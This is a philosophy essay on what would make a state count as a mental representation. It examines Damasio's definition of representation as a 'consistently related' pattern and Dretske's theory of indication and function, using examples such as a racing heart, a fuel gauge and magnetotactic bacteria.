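# Sufficient conditions for mental representation, and the difficulty of finding one in states of the body

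## What a sufficient condition for representation must achieve

A mental representation is a state of a person or animal that is about something. Someone at the kerb sees a cab coming and steps back, or puts out a hand to hail it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses this case to show what is odd about such states. The cab is in the street and the visual state is inside the body, yet the state is about the cab, and the person's behaviour fits the cab because of it. The physical state that does the representing, here a pattern of neural firing, is the *vehicle*. Its *content* is what it represents to be so, here that a cab is approaching, and this determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. Philosophers call the aboutness itself *intentionality*, a term that Franz Brentano brought back into philosophy in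 1874 and that has no special connection with doing things on purpose.

Most bodily states don't represent anything. A sunburn, for example, has causes and effects, but it is neither correct nor mistaken. Since the 1970s several philosophers, among them Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, have tried to state, in the vocabulary of natural science, a condition that guarantees that a state represents something. Other accounts, such as those of the neurologist Antonio Damasio and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, give a central place to bodily changes and the brain's mapping of them. In *Editors' introduction* (2025), written for a journal issue on the subject, Artiga and Martínez see nothing close to a consensus on what "representation" refers to, or on whether it refers to anything. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024),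 neuroscientists also report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence that the brain represents something.

The debate concerns two questions. The *status question* is what makes a state a representation at all, when other states have no content. For example, why does the firing of certain brain cells represent something, while the colour of those cells does not? The *content question* is why a representation has the content it does and no other, such as why the "place cells" of the hippocampus represent places and not days of the week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) observes that theorists have tended to concentrate on content. The philosopher William Ramsey considers status more pressing, though Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, notes that others doubt anyone has neglected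 it.

Whatever guarantees that a state means *snake* also guarantees that it means something, though the reverse doesn't hold. A formula meant to determine what states mean can therefore be tested on a state that isn't a mental representation, such as a sunburn. If it assigns the sunburn a content, it fails. A theorist can avoid the test by restricting the formula to states that are already representations, but then needs a separate account of which states those are.

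### Why a sufficient condition

A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it guarantees that thing, and necessary if the thing is impossible without it. Being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle but not necessary, since some rectangles are not squares. Having four sides is necessary but does not guarantee that a shape is a rectangle. A single state that meets a proposed condition but represents nothing is enough to refute the claim that the condition is sufficient for representation. A state that represents without meeting the condition shows only that there is another way to represent.

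Fodor asked for sufficient conditions, and Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content* what they would achieve. One set of properties *supervenes* on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. If facts about meaning supervene on physical facts, then for every property such as *believing that Lully was a better composer than Purcell* there is some physical property that necessitates it. It is mysterious how an arrangement of molecules could necessitate an opinion about composers, and a condition that is plainly physical and recognisably sufficient would remove the mystery. The condition must be recognisably sufficient because a full inventory of a person's molecules, surroundings and history might well guarantee that the person is thinking of Purcell, but nobody who read it would understand why.

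Fodor's motive for seeking a sufficient condition was his conviction that "if aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian doubts that this follows, since he sees no obvious reason why a property must rest on the properties physics lists in order to be real. The search for a condition can go on without settling this, because a person may want to know what makes a state represent without holding that aboutness is unreal unless someone finds the answer.

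Counterexamples depend on judgments about cases, so there must be some reason to trust those judgments. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, compares them with judgments about water. Nobody began with a definition of water, but a theory would be suspect if it implied that none of the stuff people call water is water. A theory would also be suspect if it implied that people are usually wildly wrong about what they think. Judgments about clear cases therefore count as evidence, though they can be wrong. Robert Rupert, whom Ward cites as a critic of Ramsey, goes further and argues that representation, as a scientific posit, need not match the ordinary notion at all.

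### Meaning that can be false

Smoke means fire in a different way than a sentence about fire means something. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, supplied the standard test for telling the two apart. Nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles," because the spots meant measles only if he had them. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can add, without contradiction, that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called the spots' meaning *natural* and the rings' meaning *non-natural*.

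Natural meaning leaves no room for falsehood. When someone takes stage fog for smoke and shouts "fire", only the person is mistaken. Many states of the body have natural meaning. A sunburn means hours in the sun, just as spots mean measles. So natural meaning cannot distinguish representations from other things, because nearly everything has it and because thoughts and perceptions can be false.

Meaning is *derived* when it depends on how people treat or interpret something. A red octagon at a crossing means *stop* only because people have agreed to treat it that way. Similarly, a thermometer's column represents 10°C only because someone reads it so. But some states must have *underived* meaning. If a brain state had content only because somebody interpreted it, the interpreter's own states would need an interpreter, and Ryder points out that this threatens an infinite regress. Grice's analysis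 of non-natural meaning doesn't explain underived meaning, because it explains what a speaker means in terms of an intention, which is already about something. The speaker intends to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, mental content must be both non-natural and underived, which makes it hard to account for. Smoke's meaning is underived but natural, while the bus bell's is non-natural but derived.

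### What the condition has to do

**It must use only non-semantic terms.** An account of meaning that uses the word "means" assumes what it is supposed to explain. Fodor therefore ruled out expressions like "refers to" and "denotes", according to *Has content been naturalized?*. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, asks for illuminating connections between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative, without insisting on strict reduction. An account can also depend on semantic notions without stating them. One proposal is that a state means whatever it would correlate with under ideal viewing conditions. Cohen replies, in *Information and Content*, that the ideal conditions for judging that there is a paramecium in the room require looking through a microscope, while those for judging that there is an aardvark exclude it. We therefore have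 to know what a state means before we can tell which conditions are ideal for it.

**A sufficient condition must exclude states that merely occur.** In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey complains that "representation" now often means little more than an inner or causally relevant state. If responding reliably to something were enough, the immune system would represent infections, and the claim that minds work by representing would not be a discovery. Ramsey also warns against conditions so demanding that real representations fail them. This is a lesser fault in a merely sufficient condition, which can miss some representations without being false, but a condition that no actual perception met would be useless.

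A sufficient condition for representation must pick out one object from the causal chain. A fuel gauge represents the level of petrol in the tank, but its needle also varies with the current in its lead wire. When someone sees a cab, their visual state likewise depends on the cab, the light from it, and activity in the retina. Their behaviour has to fit the cab, because the cab is what can hit them. The *distality problem* is the difficulty of saying why the state represents the cab and not a nearer link in the chain. Properties that occur together raise a similar difficulty at a single link. Ryder notes that whoever sees a tuba sees a brass instrument, but need not recognise it as one or know what a brass instrument is.

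A sufficient condition for representation must **allow error**, because a state is a belief that today is sunny, for example, only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a crude causal theory that fails this test, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused the state, its content on this theory must be *cat or small fox*, which makes Joan right. Any other apparent mistake would change the content in the same way, so no mistake is possible. This is one form of what Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. States that direct action instead of describing the world, such as intentions, go wrong differently. A command is never false, but people may fail to carry it out, or it may be one that nobody should obey.

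A sufficient condition for representation must allow for absent objects. People think about things that are far away, long past, or imaginary, and Martínez adds hallucinations and beliefs about tree spirits. A causal relation requires both a cause and an effect, so a causal theory must explain how a state can represent something that didn't cause it. A theorist can reply that a hallucinated snake gets its content from what normally causes states of that type. This reply is promising for snakes, but it doesn't work for tree spirits because they have never caused anything.

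**A sufficient condition must show what difference representing makes to behaviour.** In an example of Dretske's, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings plays no part in shattering it. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes this example to show what an account of representation has to avoid. Ramsey makes a related demand, that a state's content be pertinent to how the system uses it. Tree rings record a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses that record. Even when a system does use a state, Shea concedes, someone could describe every step from stimulation to movement without mentioning content. He replies that such a description leaves out how the steps connect with the objects around the organism, and so how the organism copes with those objects.

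Meeting one of these requirements makes another harder to meet. A strict causal link is easy to state in physical terms, but it rules out error. A looser link allows error, but the condition must then distinguish the causes that fix the content from those that produce errors, without appealing to the content itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no general agreement on how to do this.

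### The body as sign and as thing sensed

A bodily event can represent something or be represented. A heart that races at a threat might be a vehicle, something that represents danger. It might also be what another state represents, as when a person feels their heart pounding. Sensing the body's internal condition is called *interoception*, and when a person senses their heart successfully, a state of the brain has content about the heart.

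If a feeling represents a state of the body, it does not follow that the state of the body represents anything. The sting of a sunburn may well represent damage to the skin, but the skin represents nothing. The two claims are easier to confuse in the case of the heart, because a pounding heart seems to be a sign of something as well as something felt. Against treating the heartbeat as a vehicle of representation, Ward borrows an observation from the philosopher Carolyn Price that the heart's squeezing causes the blood to carry oxygen around the body, but it would be unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to do so. That example concerns the heart's ordinary work, and it remains open whether a heart that speeds up in response to a snake is any different.

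Even the feeling of a racing heart might represent the heart rate, the danger, or the snake that poses it. So a sufficient condition has to classify bodily events correctly both when they might represent something and when they might be what is represented. Classifying the feeling correctly doesn't settle whether the racing heart itself represents anything.

### Six bodily events

The following events differ in what causes them, in what responds to them, and in how readily people describe them as being about something. Each can also occur without its usual cause. In such cases, a theory has to specify whether anything has gone wrong and, if so, whether it is an error of representation.

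1. Skin reddens in the sun. Ultraviolet light damages cells, small blood vessels widen, and the redness appears some hours later. A doctor can judge the exposure from it. A sunlamp has the same effect.
2. The pancreas releases insulin as blood sugar rises. Its beta cells take in more glucose and secrete more of the hormone, and muscle and fat cells elsewhere respond by taking up sugar. Some diabetes drugs make the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar has not risen.
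3. Pressure sensors in an artery fire with blood pressure. These are nerve endings in the artery wall that respond to stretch. When they fire faster, the brainstem slows the heart and lets blood vessels widen. A firm finger on the right spot of the neck can make them fire faster with no rise in blood pressure.
4. A damaged tooth hurts. Nerve endings inside the tooth respond to the damage, and the person feels pain at a place and stops chewing on that side. Sometimes the pain seems to come from a healthy neighbour, and a heart attack can make the jaw ache when every tooth is sound.
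5. A heart races at the sight of a snake. Nerves and adrenaline speed it up, and more blood reaches the muscles. Climbing stairs speeds it up too.
6. The snake causes a visual state. Light from the animal reaches the retina, activity spreads through the visual areas of the brain, and the person freezes or jumps back. A coiled hose in poor light can bring about much the same state.

Before hearing any theory, nearly everyone would agree that the reddened skin represents nothing and that the visual state represents a snake. Most people would probably say that the toothache represents something too, with less agreement about whether it represents the damage, the tooth, or something to be done. The insulin and the pressure sensors are harder to classify. Both track a quantity and trigger a useful response, but only the sensors send signals to a brain.

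## Damasio's maps of the body and the limits of correlation

The most generous answer to hard cases like the insulin and the pressure sensors is that a mind represents everything that happens in its body. Spinoza held almost exactly this in his *Ethics* (1677). In Proposition 12 of Part 2, he concludes that if the object of the human mind is a body, "nothing can take place in that body without being perceived by the mind." He drew this conclusion from his metaphysics, not from studying bodies. He held that God has an idea of every thing, that ideas follow one another in the same order as things do, and that a human mind is God's idea of one human body. So for each event in the body there is an idea in the mind, and to have that idea is to perceive the event.

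The obvious objection is that people have organs whose workings they never perceive. Marrama (2017), in *Consciousness, ideas of ideas and animation in Spinoza's Ethics*, quotes the philosopher Michael Della Rocca, who remarks that he seems to have no idea of the chemical reactions now going on in his pancreas. Della Rocca suggests Spinoza could reply that the mind does have ideas of these reactions, but not conscious ones. This reply is harder to give if Marrama is right that Spinoza never treats consciousness as something only some ideas have.

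Spinoza's argument also applies, as he says himself, to every individual thing, so even a rock has an idea corresponding to it. This doesn't make sunburned skin a representation, since for Spinoza the idea is about the skin and not the other way round. But if there is an idea of every event in every body, nothing distinguishes the events a brain represents from those it doesn't. Damasio, who wrote a book on Spinoza, also thinks the mind is primarily about the body, but unlike Spinoza he proposes a physical mechanism.

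### From the body to the brain's maps

*Minding the body* (2006), an essay by Antonio Damasio and the neurologist Hanna Damasio, begins with the signals that reach the brain from the rest of the body. Thin, slow nerve fibres run from the heart, lungs, gut and skin. Many travel in the vagus nerve, which links the brainstem to most organs of the chest and abdomen. About 80% of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, according to *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025). Chemicals in the blood also act on the brain directly, at a few places where the usual barrier between blood and brain tissue is missing. One of these, the area postrema, responds to toxins and can trigger vomiting. Signals from the muscles use faster pathways, because precise movement depends on up-to-date information about every muscle.

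These signals produce patterns of activity in the brainstem and cortex that change as the body changes. Damasio calls these patterns *maps*. The brain in turn acts on the body through nerves and hormones, completing a circuit called the *body loop*. The brain therefore causes many of the changes it maps.

Damasio also proposed a shortcut, the *as-if body loop*. The amygdala, a structure that helps to set off fear, has connections to the insular cortex, which maps the body's interior. Such connections could let the brain produce the map that goes with a racing heart before the heart speeds up, or even if it never does. Damasio and Damasio admit that the early evidence was circumstantial: the connections existed, and a simulation would save time and energy. They later found support in mirror neurons, cells that become active when a monkey sits still and watches a person move a hand or mouth.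 But those cells respond to somebody else's action, so it is an inference by analogy that a brain also simulates its own racing heart while the heart is calm.

The two loops are part of Damasio's theory of emotion and feeling, which he uses as technical terms. An *emotion* is a set of responses in the body and brain, and a *feeling* is the experience of those responses. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he sets out a sequence of five steps, which runs as follows when someone meets a snake.

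1. Light from the snake produces visual patterns in the brain. The person need not be conscious of the snake or recognise it.
2. The visual patterns activate sites, such as the amygdala, that respond to things of that class.
3. These sites set off the emotion. The heart speeds up, hormones enter the blood and muscles tense.
4. *First-order maps* of the body change, through the body loop, the as-if loop or both, and a feeling emerges.
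5. *Second-order maps* form. They map the relation between the snake and the organism, that is, the change that one has made in the other.

Damasio calls the first-order maps of the organism, taken together, the *proto-self*. The second-order maps give rise to *core consciousness*, the sense of being the one who sees the snake.

Damasio uses the word "represent" for several relations. Visual patterns represent a snake, first-order maps represent a heart, and second-order maps represent what the snake did to the organism. Mosca (2000), in *A Review Essay on Antonio Damasio's The Feeling of What Happens*, complains that Damasio uses the word in more than one sense, since in several passages it means something closer to "display" or "constitute". Damasio does give a definition of the word.

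### "Consistently related to something"

In the appendix to his book, Damasio defines a representation as a "pattern that is consistently related to something." The pattern may be a mental image or a coherent set of neural activities in a specific region of the brain. He calls this usage conventional and transparent. He adds that he does not mean that the pattern copies the object, and that he has no idea how faithful such patterns are to the things they refer to.

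The disclaimer is not a problem in itself, because sentences containing the word "snake" can be true or false even though the word doesn't resemble a snake. But something other than resemblance has to determine when a pattern is correct, and the only candidate in the definition is the consistent relation.

That relation is easy to find. As an anaesthetist raises the dose of propofol, slow waves grow in the patient's frontal cortex. The waves are a coherent pattern in a specific region, consistently related to the drug. Yet nobody thinks the unconscious patient's brain is representing propofol. Damasio could answer that the brain doesn't use the waves to regulate anything. That may be the right answer, but it adds a condition about use that the definition doesn't contain.

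Mosca's objection is that the definition leaves no room for error. It is brief in the original, and spelled out it has five steps.

1. A representation can be mistaken. An amputee may feel pain in a foot that is no longer there.
2. On Damasio's definition, a pattern represents whatever it is consistently related to.
3. What relates a pattern to a thing, on this account, is only that the thing brings the pattern about.
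4. So everything that brings the pattern about has the same claim to be what it represents. This includes the damaged nerve in the amputee's stump.
5. So the pattern is never mistaken, which contradicts the first step.

Mosca supports the first step with phantom pains, blindsight, agnosias, illusions and hallucinations. Blindsight is a weaker example, since people respond to objects they report not seeing, which looks more like a missing experience than a false one, but phantom pains and hallucinations are enough. The full-body illusion, which *Core-self and affective-self* discusses, is closer to Damasio's own subject. In this illusion, people feel as if a virtual body were their own. If first-order maps of the body underlie that feeling, those maps can go wrong too. Mosca points out that on Damasio's definition they can't, and asks why Damasio should speak of representations at all when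 his theory deals only with registering physical changes.

The fourth step is the most open to objection, because "consistently" need not mean "always". If a pattern follows damage to the foot 95 times in 100, the two are consistently related, and the other five occasions could be mistakes. Mosca does not consider this reply, which works only if the right cause can be identified by frequency.

### A hundred racing hearts

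Suppose a person's heart races 100 times in a month, 60 times because of exercise, 25 because of fear and 15 because of caffeine. Each episode of fear involves a real danger, such as a snake. Could the racing heart, or the brain's map of it, represent danger because it correlates with danger?

The correlation is poor, since three out of four episodes involve no danger. A theorist might hope to improve it by counting only the faster heartbeats.

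| Heart rate above | Exercise | Fear | Caffeine | All episodes | Share with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 beats a minute | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 25% |
| 140 beats a minute | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 25% |
| 170 beats a minute | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11% |

Raising the heart-rate threshold to 140 excludes all the cases caused by caffeine, but it also excludes so many frights that the share of remaining cases involving danger stays the same. At 170 that share falls, because a hard run raises this person's heart rate more than most frights do.

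With other numbers, there might be a threshold that episodes cross only in the presence of danger. Every episode above it would then occur when danger is present, and an episode below it would not represent danger at all, so neither could be a false alarm. The threshold would therefore rule out the error that the theorist was trying to make room for.

Another proposal is that a state represents its most common cause. Here that is exercise, so the racing heart represents exertion, and it misrepresents whenever a snake causes it. But if the person gives up running and the episodes due to exercise fall from 60 to 20, fear becomes the most common cause, with 25. The racing heart would then represent danger, even though the same nerves produce the same heartbeat. The distality problem also arises again, because the pacemaker cells in the heart fired faster before all 100 of the original episodes.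 That makes their firing a more common cause than exercise, so on this proposal the racing heart would represent its own pacemaker.

A subtler measure, on which a state represents whatever it makes more probable by the largest factor, does favour danger over exertion. Suppose the person's heart races for 3% of their waking time, danger is present for 1% of it, exertion takes up 6%, and all the episodes last equally long. Given a racing heart, the probability of danger rises from 1% to 25%, a factor of 25, while the probability of exertion rises from 6% to 60%, a factor of 10. But the probability of fast firing in the pacemaker cells rises from 3% to 100%, a factor of 33, which is the largest possible here. The measure favours whatever is most tightly correlated with the heartbeat, and those things are next to it in the causal chain.

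Someone who cannot settle on one cause can say that the racing heart represents *exertion, danger or caffeine*, which makes it right 100 times out of 100. This is the general form of the disjunction problem. "A or B" is true whenever either A or B is true, so adding a cause to the content never lowers the share of occasions on which the content holds, and raises it whenever the added cause sometimes acts alone. If a theory assigns whichever content holds most often, it will always assign the longest list of causes, and none of them will count as a source of error.

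The table doesn't distinguish the causes that fix the content from those that merely set the state off. The column for fear looks special only to a reader who already thinks that a racing heart is about danger. Similarly, the 95 cases of damage to the foot don't establish that the pain is about the foot. The frequencies are just as compatible with a pattern that represents *damage to the foot or to the nerve from it*, and is right in all 100 cases. The other five seem like mistakes because everyone already takes the pain to be about the foot.

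Mosca mentions one possible way of making the separation, taken from Millikan and Daniel Dennett. A state's content could be what would cause it in normal circumstances, meaning those in which a correct representation serves a function that natural selection has given it. The objection to Damasio's definition doesn't depend on this account, because the definition could be incomplete even if nobody knew how to complete it.

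### Unfelt events and unrepresented ones

Della Rocca's remark about his pancreas can be made more exact, because a person may fail to notice a bodily event for either of two reasons. The brain receives no signals about some events, such as the individual reactions inside a beta cell, although it does receive signals about the sugar and insulin in the blood. It receives signals about other events and regulates them without the person being aware of it. Blood pressure is the clearest example. People do feel some events, such as a full bladder, a damaged tooth or a pounding heart.

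Damasio's theory gives no support to the view that a body state is represented when, and only when, somebody feels it. Damasio and Damasio say that the brain needs accurate, current information about the body so that it can coordinate the body without the person's awareness. In *The Feeling of What Happens*, even mental images may be nonconscious, and they are still representations. So on this theory the brainstem represents blood pressure though nobody feels it. Della Rocca's reply on Spinoza's behalf, that the ideas exist but are not conscious, has some plausibility for blood pressure but none for a reaction that leaves no trace in the brain.

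A feeling can also occur without the event that seems to be felt. With the phantom foot, there is pain but no injury where the pain seems to be. The feeling may still represent an injury to the foot, though wrongly.

The conditions Damasio has added to his theory are conditions on feeling. He holds that a map of the body is necessary for a feeling but not sufficient. Other requirements probably include how intense the mapped event is and how awake the person is, and he admits that nobody has yet identified them all. Singer and Damasio write that the feelings that help keep the body in balance, such as hunger and thirst, emerge when the body departs significantly from that balance. Even as a condition on feeling, this needs qualifying, because high blood pressure is a significant and dangerous departure and most people who have it feel nothing. With a complete list of conditions, we would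 know when a map of the heart becomes a feeling, but we would still be assuming that it is a map *of the heart*.

In an interview, Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio also says that representing the state of one's own organism "can only occur in organisms that have nervous systems." Bacteria regulate themselves, but in his view they have no information about their own bodies. Damasio and Damasio (2024) argue in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that bacteria and plants sense things and respond to them, often intelligently, but can't make maps or images of their own parts because they have no nervous system.

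This condition is necessary, but the anaesthetised patient meets it, so adding it to the 1999 definition cannot produce a sufficient condition. The argument for it also fits badly with the rest of the theory. Damasio and Damasio argue that because bacteria have no explicit knowledge of what goes on inside them, they do not represent the problems they solve. But a person has no explicit knowledge of the pressure in their arteries either. If lacking such knowledge were enough to rule out representation, the unfelt regulation of blood pressure would not involve representation, and Damasio holds that it does. The appeal to maps is more promising, because a map has parts that correspond to parts of the body, and a chemical concentration in a bacterium may have nothing like that. But this appeal needs an account of which correspondences make something a map, and Damasio says only that they are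 not point-to-point and need not be faithful.

### Can the as-if loop supply the missing error?

Mosca's objection may seem to overlook the as-if loop, which is half of the theory. When this loop operates, the brain maps a racing heart while the heart beats calmly. Damasio and Damasio say that we then perceive the body state as occurring even though it is not. The content of our perception doesn't match how things are, so it is misrepresentation, which Mosca says the theory does not allow for.

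The reply shows that Damasio's theory needs misrepresentation, but not that his definition allows it. Sometimes a racing heart causes the pattern in the insular cortex, and sometimes the amygdala causes it on its own. If both happen regularly, the pattern is consistently related to *a racing heart or an active amygdala*, and it is correct in both cases. Calling the second case a simulation of a racing heart assumes that the pattern gets its content from the heart even when the amygdala causes it. This assumption is reasonable, and one could defend it by saying that the region exists to keep track of the body, or that the pattern first arose through the body loop. But the first defence appeals to a function and the second to a history, rather than to a consistent relation.

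The as-if map may not be an error. Damasio and Damasio explain that in emotion, information about the body need not be faithful as long as the *kind* of emotion is clear. If the map's function is to mark the onset of fear, then an as-if map that appears when a snake does serves that function even if the heart is calm. The same pattern would then misrepresent the heart while correctly representing something else. Prinz takes the related view that emotions are feelings of the body that represent things like danger or loss. Damasio's definition doesn't determine which of the two contents the pattern has, because the pattern is related to both.

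A second reply is that Damasio set out to explain how feelings and consciousness arise, not to explain content, and that he defines "representation" in a glossary only so that he can proceed with that explanation. This is fair, and it limits what Mosca's objection can show. Damasio's main evidence that consciousness depends on the brainstem comes from patients who lost consciousness completely after damage there, and the meaning of "representation" doesn't affect how strong that evidence is. A neurologist also doesn't need a theory of intentionality to find out which regions respond to the heart.

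But the reply makes it harder to explain core consciousness, which the theory attributes to second-order maps of what an object has done to the organism. If nothing makes the first-order patterns represent the snake and the body, it is hard to see how a further pattern, consistently related to them, could represent the relation between a snake and a body. The explanation relies on content throughout, so it needs an account of what gives the patterns their content. *Core-self and affective-self* raises another problem for the second-order maps. Representing one's whole body may explain how one is conscious of oneself as a physical thing among others, but it doesn't follow that it explains the sense of being the subject who has the experience, which the maps were meant to explain.

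### The six bodily events

The table shows whether each of the six events counts as a representation, first if any consistent relation is enough, and then under Damasio's actual definition, which applies only to patterns in the brain or mind.

| Event | Any consistent relation | Patterns in the brain or mind only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin reddens | Represents ultraviolet light, from the sun or a lamp | Represents nothing |
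| Pancreas releases insulin | Represents high blood sugar or a diabetes drug | Represents nothing |
| Pressure sensors fire | Represent stretch in the artery wall | The sensors represent nothing, but a pattern in the brainstem represents the stretch |
| Tooth hurts | Represents damage to that tooth or its neighbour, or a heart attack | The same |
| Heart races at a snake | Represents exertion, danger or caffeine | The heart represents nothing, but the brain's map represents a racing heart or an active amygdala |
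| Snake causes a visual state | Represents a snake or a coiled hose | The same |

Correlation alone can't be sufficient for representation, because then the reddened skin would have a content. Damasio's definition avoids this result only because skin isn't part of the brain, and it gives no reason why location should matter. A pressure-sensing nerve ending in the artery wall and a cell in the brainstem fire in step with the same stretch, and both belong to the circuit that slows the heart. Yet under the definition only the brainstem cell contributes to a representation, because it is in the brain.

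The definition matches common opinion that the toothache and the visual state represent something, but it gives them the wrong content. A person whose jaw aches during a heart attack and who goes to the dentist is wrong about where the trouble is. Yet under the definition the pain is accurate, because heart attacks are among its regular causes. Likewise, someone who takes a garden hose for a snake and jumps back has correctly seen "a snake or a hose", so the jump can't be explained by a mistake in their vision.

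## Dretske on states whose function is to carry information

Fred Dretske began with a relation much stricter than Damasio's. He called it *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if:

1. C obtains, and
2. given R and certain background conditions K, the probability of C is one: P(C | R, K) = 1.

The background conditions, or *channel conditions*, are the standing facts that the connection depends on. A fuel gauge's needle indicates half a tank only while the wiring is sound and the battery is charged. In Dretske's first version, from 1981, what a state indicated also depended on what an observer already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he had to remove this dependence because knowledge is itself about something.

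Indication cannot be false, since the first clause requires C to obtain. In this respect it is Grice's natural meaning with a probability attached.

Because only 25 of the 100 racing hearts came with danger, the second clause implies that a racing heart doesn't indicate danger even on those 25 occasions. It indicates only *exertion, danger or caffeine*. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the general rule that a state carries the information that some condition in a set obtains, where the set is the smallest one that makes this certain. If someone sometimes takes horses for cows, their "cow" state indicates *cow or horse*. So the strict definition doesn't solve the disjunction problem.

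Dretske requires a probability of one because certainty is preserved through any number of links in a chain. Suppose instead that 95% were enough, that a needle is 95% reliable about the current in its wire, and that the current is 95% reliable about the petrol. If the two kinds of failure are independent and never cancel out, the needle is right about the petrol only about 90% of the time. The needle would still carry information about the current, and the current about the petrol, but the needle would carry none about the petrol.

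The drawback is that what a state indicates depends heavily on the channel conditions. A certain visual state indicates a snake if the absence of garden hoses is one of those conditions, and *a snake or a hose* if it isn't. Dretske needs a reason for choosing between the two that doesn't assume the state is about snakes.

### The fuel gauge and its borrowed function

Representation must be more than indication because, unlike indication, it can be wrong. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defines a representational system as one "whose function it is to indicate" how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. A thing can fail to perform its function, as a blocked drain does, so a system can misrepresent when it fails to indicate what it is supposed to.

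In a typical fuel gauge, a float rests on the petrol. As the float sinks, it changes the current in a wire, and the current moves the needle. When everything works, the needle indicates the amount of petrol, the current and the height of the float. It represents only the amount of petrol, because that is what the makers installed it to indicate. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, makes the same point about a thermometer, which does not represent sweater sales even though a long run of readings below freezing may indicate that they will rise.

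If the float sticks halfway while the tank runs dry, the needle no longer indicates half a tank, since the tank isn't half full. But it still has the function of indicating the petrol level, so it misrepresents. The theory distinguishes this false representation from no representation. In a note to *Experience as Representation*, Dretske points out that a switched-off instrument doesn't misrepresent anything, even if its needle happens to rest at zero.

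But the gauge gets its function from people. If an electrician takes it out of the car and uses it to measure current, the needle then represents current. Feser (2010) makes a similar point about a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is there. People still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is the function they gave the bell. The bell and the gauge therefore have only derived meaning, and Dretske needed functions that nobody assigned.

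### Bacteria steered by magnets

In 1986 Dretske looked for a natural case of misrepresentation in marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets called *magnetosomes*, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim along it reach sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die. No designer gave the magnetosomes a function, yet they seem to misrepresent something.

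Dretske saw that this depends on how one describes the magnetosomes' function. If their function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, the bar magnet caused them to misrepresent its location. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they performed it perfectly, and the bacteria died because the field no longer led to safety. Evolution doesn't obviously favour either description, because the magnetosomes helped the bacteria's ancestors find safe water by responding to the field. *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, by Balthazar, sets out the philosopher Karen Neander's view that whatever was selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both.

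We could deny that bacteria represent anything without losing much, but the question of whether they represent the water or the field is a case of the distality problem, which arises for every perception. The visual system indicates a cab by way of light and retinal activity, and evolution selected it for responding to those too, so appealing to function doesn't remove the problem.

Giving the bacteria a second sense doesn't do much to settle what their states represent. If they could also find the sediment by its darkness, a state that either sense could produce might represent oxygen-free water, but it might equally represent the disjunction *magnetic north or dim light*.

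### Learning an open-ended set of routes

Dretske's answer in 1986 was that a state has determinate content only if the creature can learn an unlimited number of signs of the thing the state represents. An animal might learn to detect a predator by its outline, then by its smell, and later by a bird's alarm call. Because it could go on to learn any number of other signs, there is never a fixed list of them that its inner state has the function of indicating. The predator is the one thing that all these ways of detecting it have in common.

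Dretske's answer is ingenious, but philosophers dispute whether it works. At any moment the animal has learned only finitely many signs of the predator, so someone could say that its state represents the presence of one of those signs, not the predator. Dretske can reply that the state's function doesn't change each time the set of learned signs does. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that learning gave the state the function of indicating the predator.

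The objection from innate perception is more damaging. Some perceptual systems work without having to learn new routes to their objects. If determinate content requires such learning, the states these systems produce have no determinate content, and neither does a newborn's pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988, which left his account without a solution to the distality problem for innate perception.

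Peter Schulte has since revived the idea without requiring learning. He relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which keep track of a stable property while the stimulation changes. His example, as Balthazar reports it, is a toad whose visual cells respond to small, long, worm-like things. The cells respond to an object 1 cm high both when it fills 2 degrees of the toad's view, from about 29 cm away, and when it fills 32 degrees, from under 2 cm. Across the cases for which evolution selected the system, the object's size stays the same but the pattern on the retina varies. So the cells' function is to respond to the object, not to any one pattern.

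Balthazar replies that this depends on the toad's history. If the ancestral toads had always met their prey at one distance and in one light, a single retinal pattern would have accompanied every success, and the mechanism would have made no difference. This objection is minor, since real toads had no such history. His main argument concerns colour. A white object in dim light and a grey one in bright light can send the same amount of light to the eye, but he argues that all the successful cases still share some stimulation close to the eye. Schulte's proposal still improves on the 1986 answer, because it lets an animal represent distant things before it has learned anything.

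### Recruitment, and what content explains

Content should also make a difference to behaviour. Dretske had noted in 1984 that someone can use a photograph of a black horse to cover a hole in the wall, and that what the photograph shows has nothing to do with how it covers the hole. An inner state could likewise cause a movement without its content mattering, just as a soprano's singing can shatter a glass whatever her words mean.

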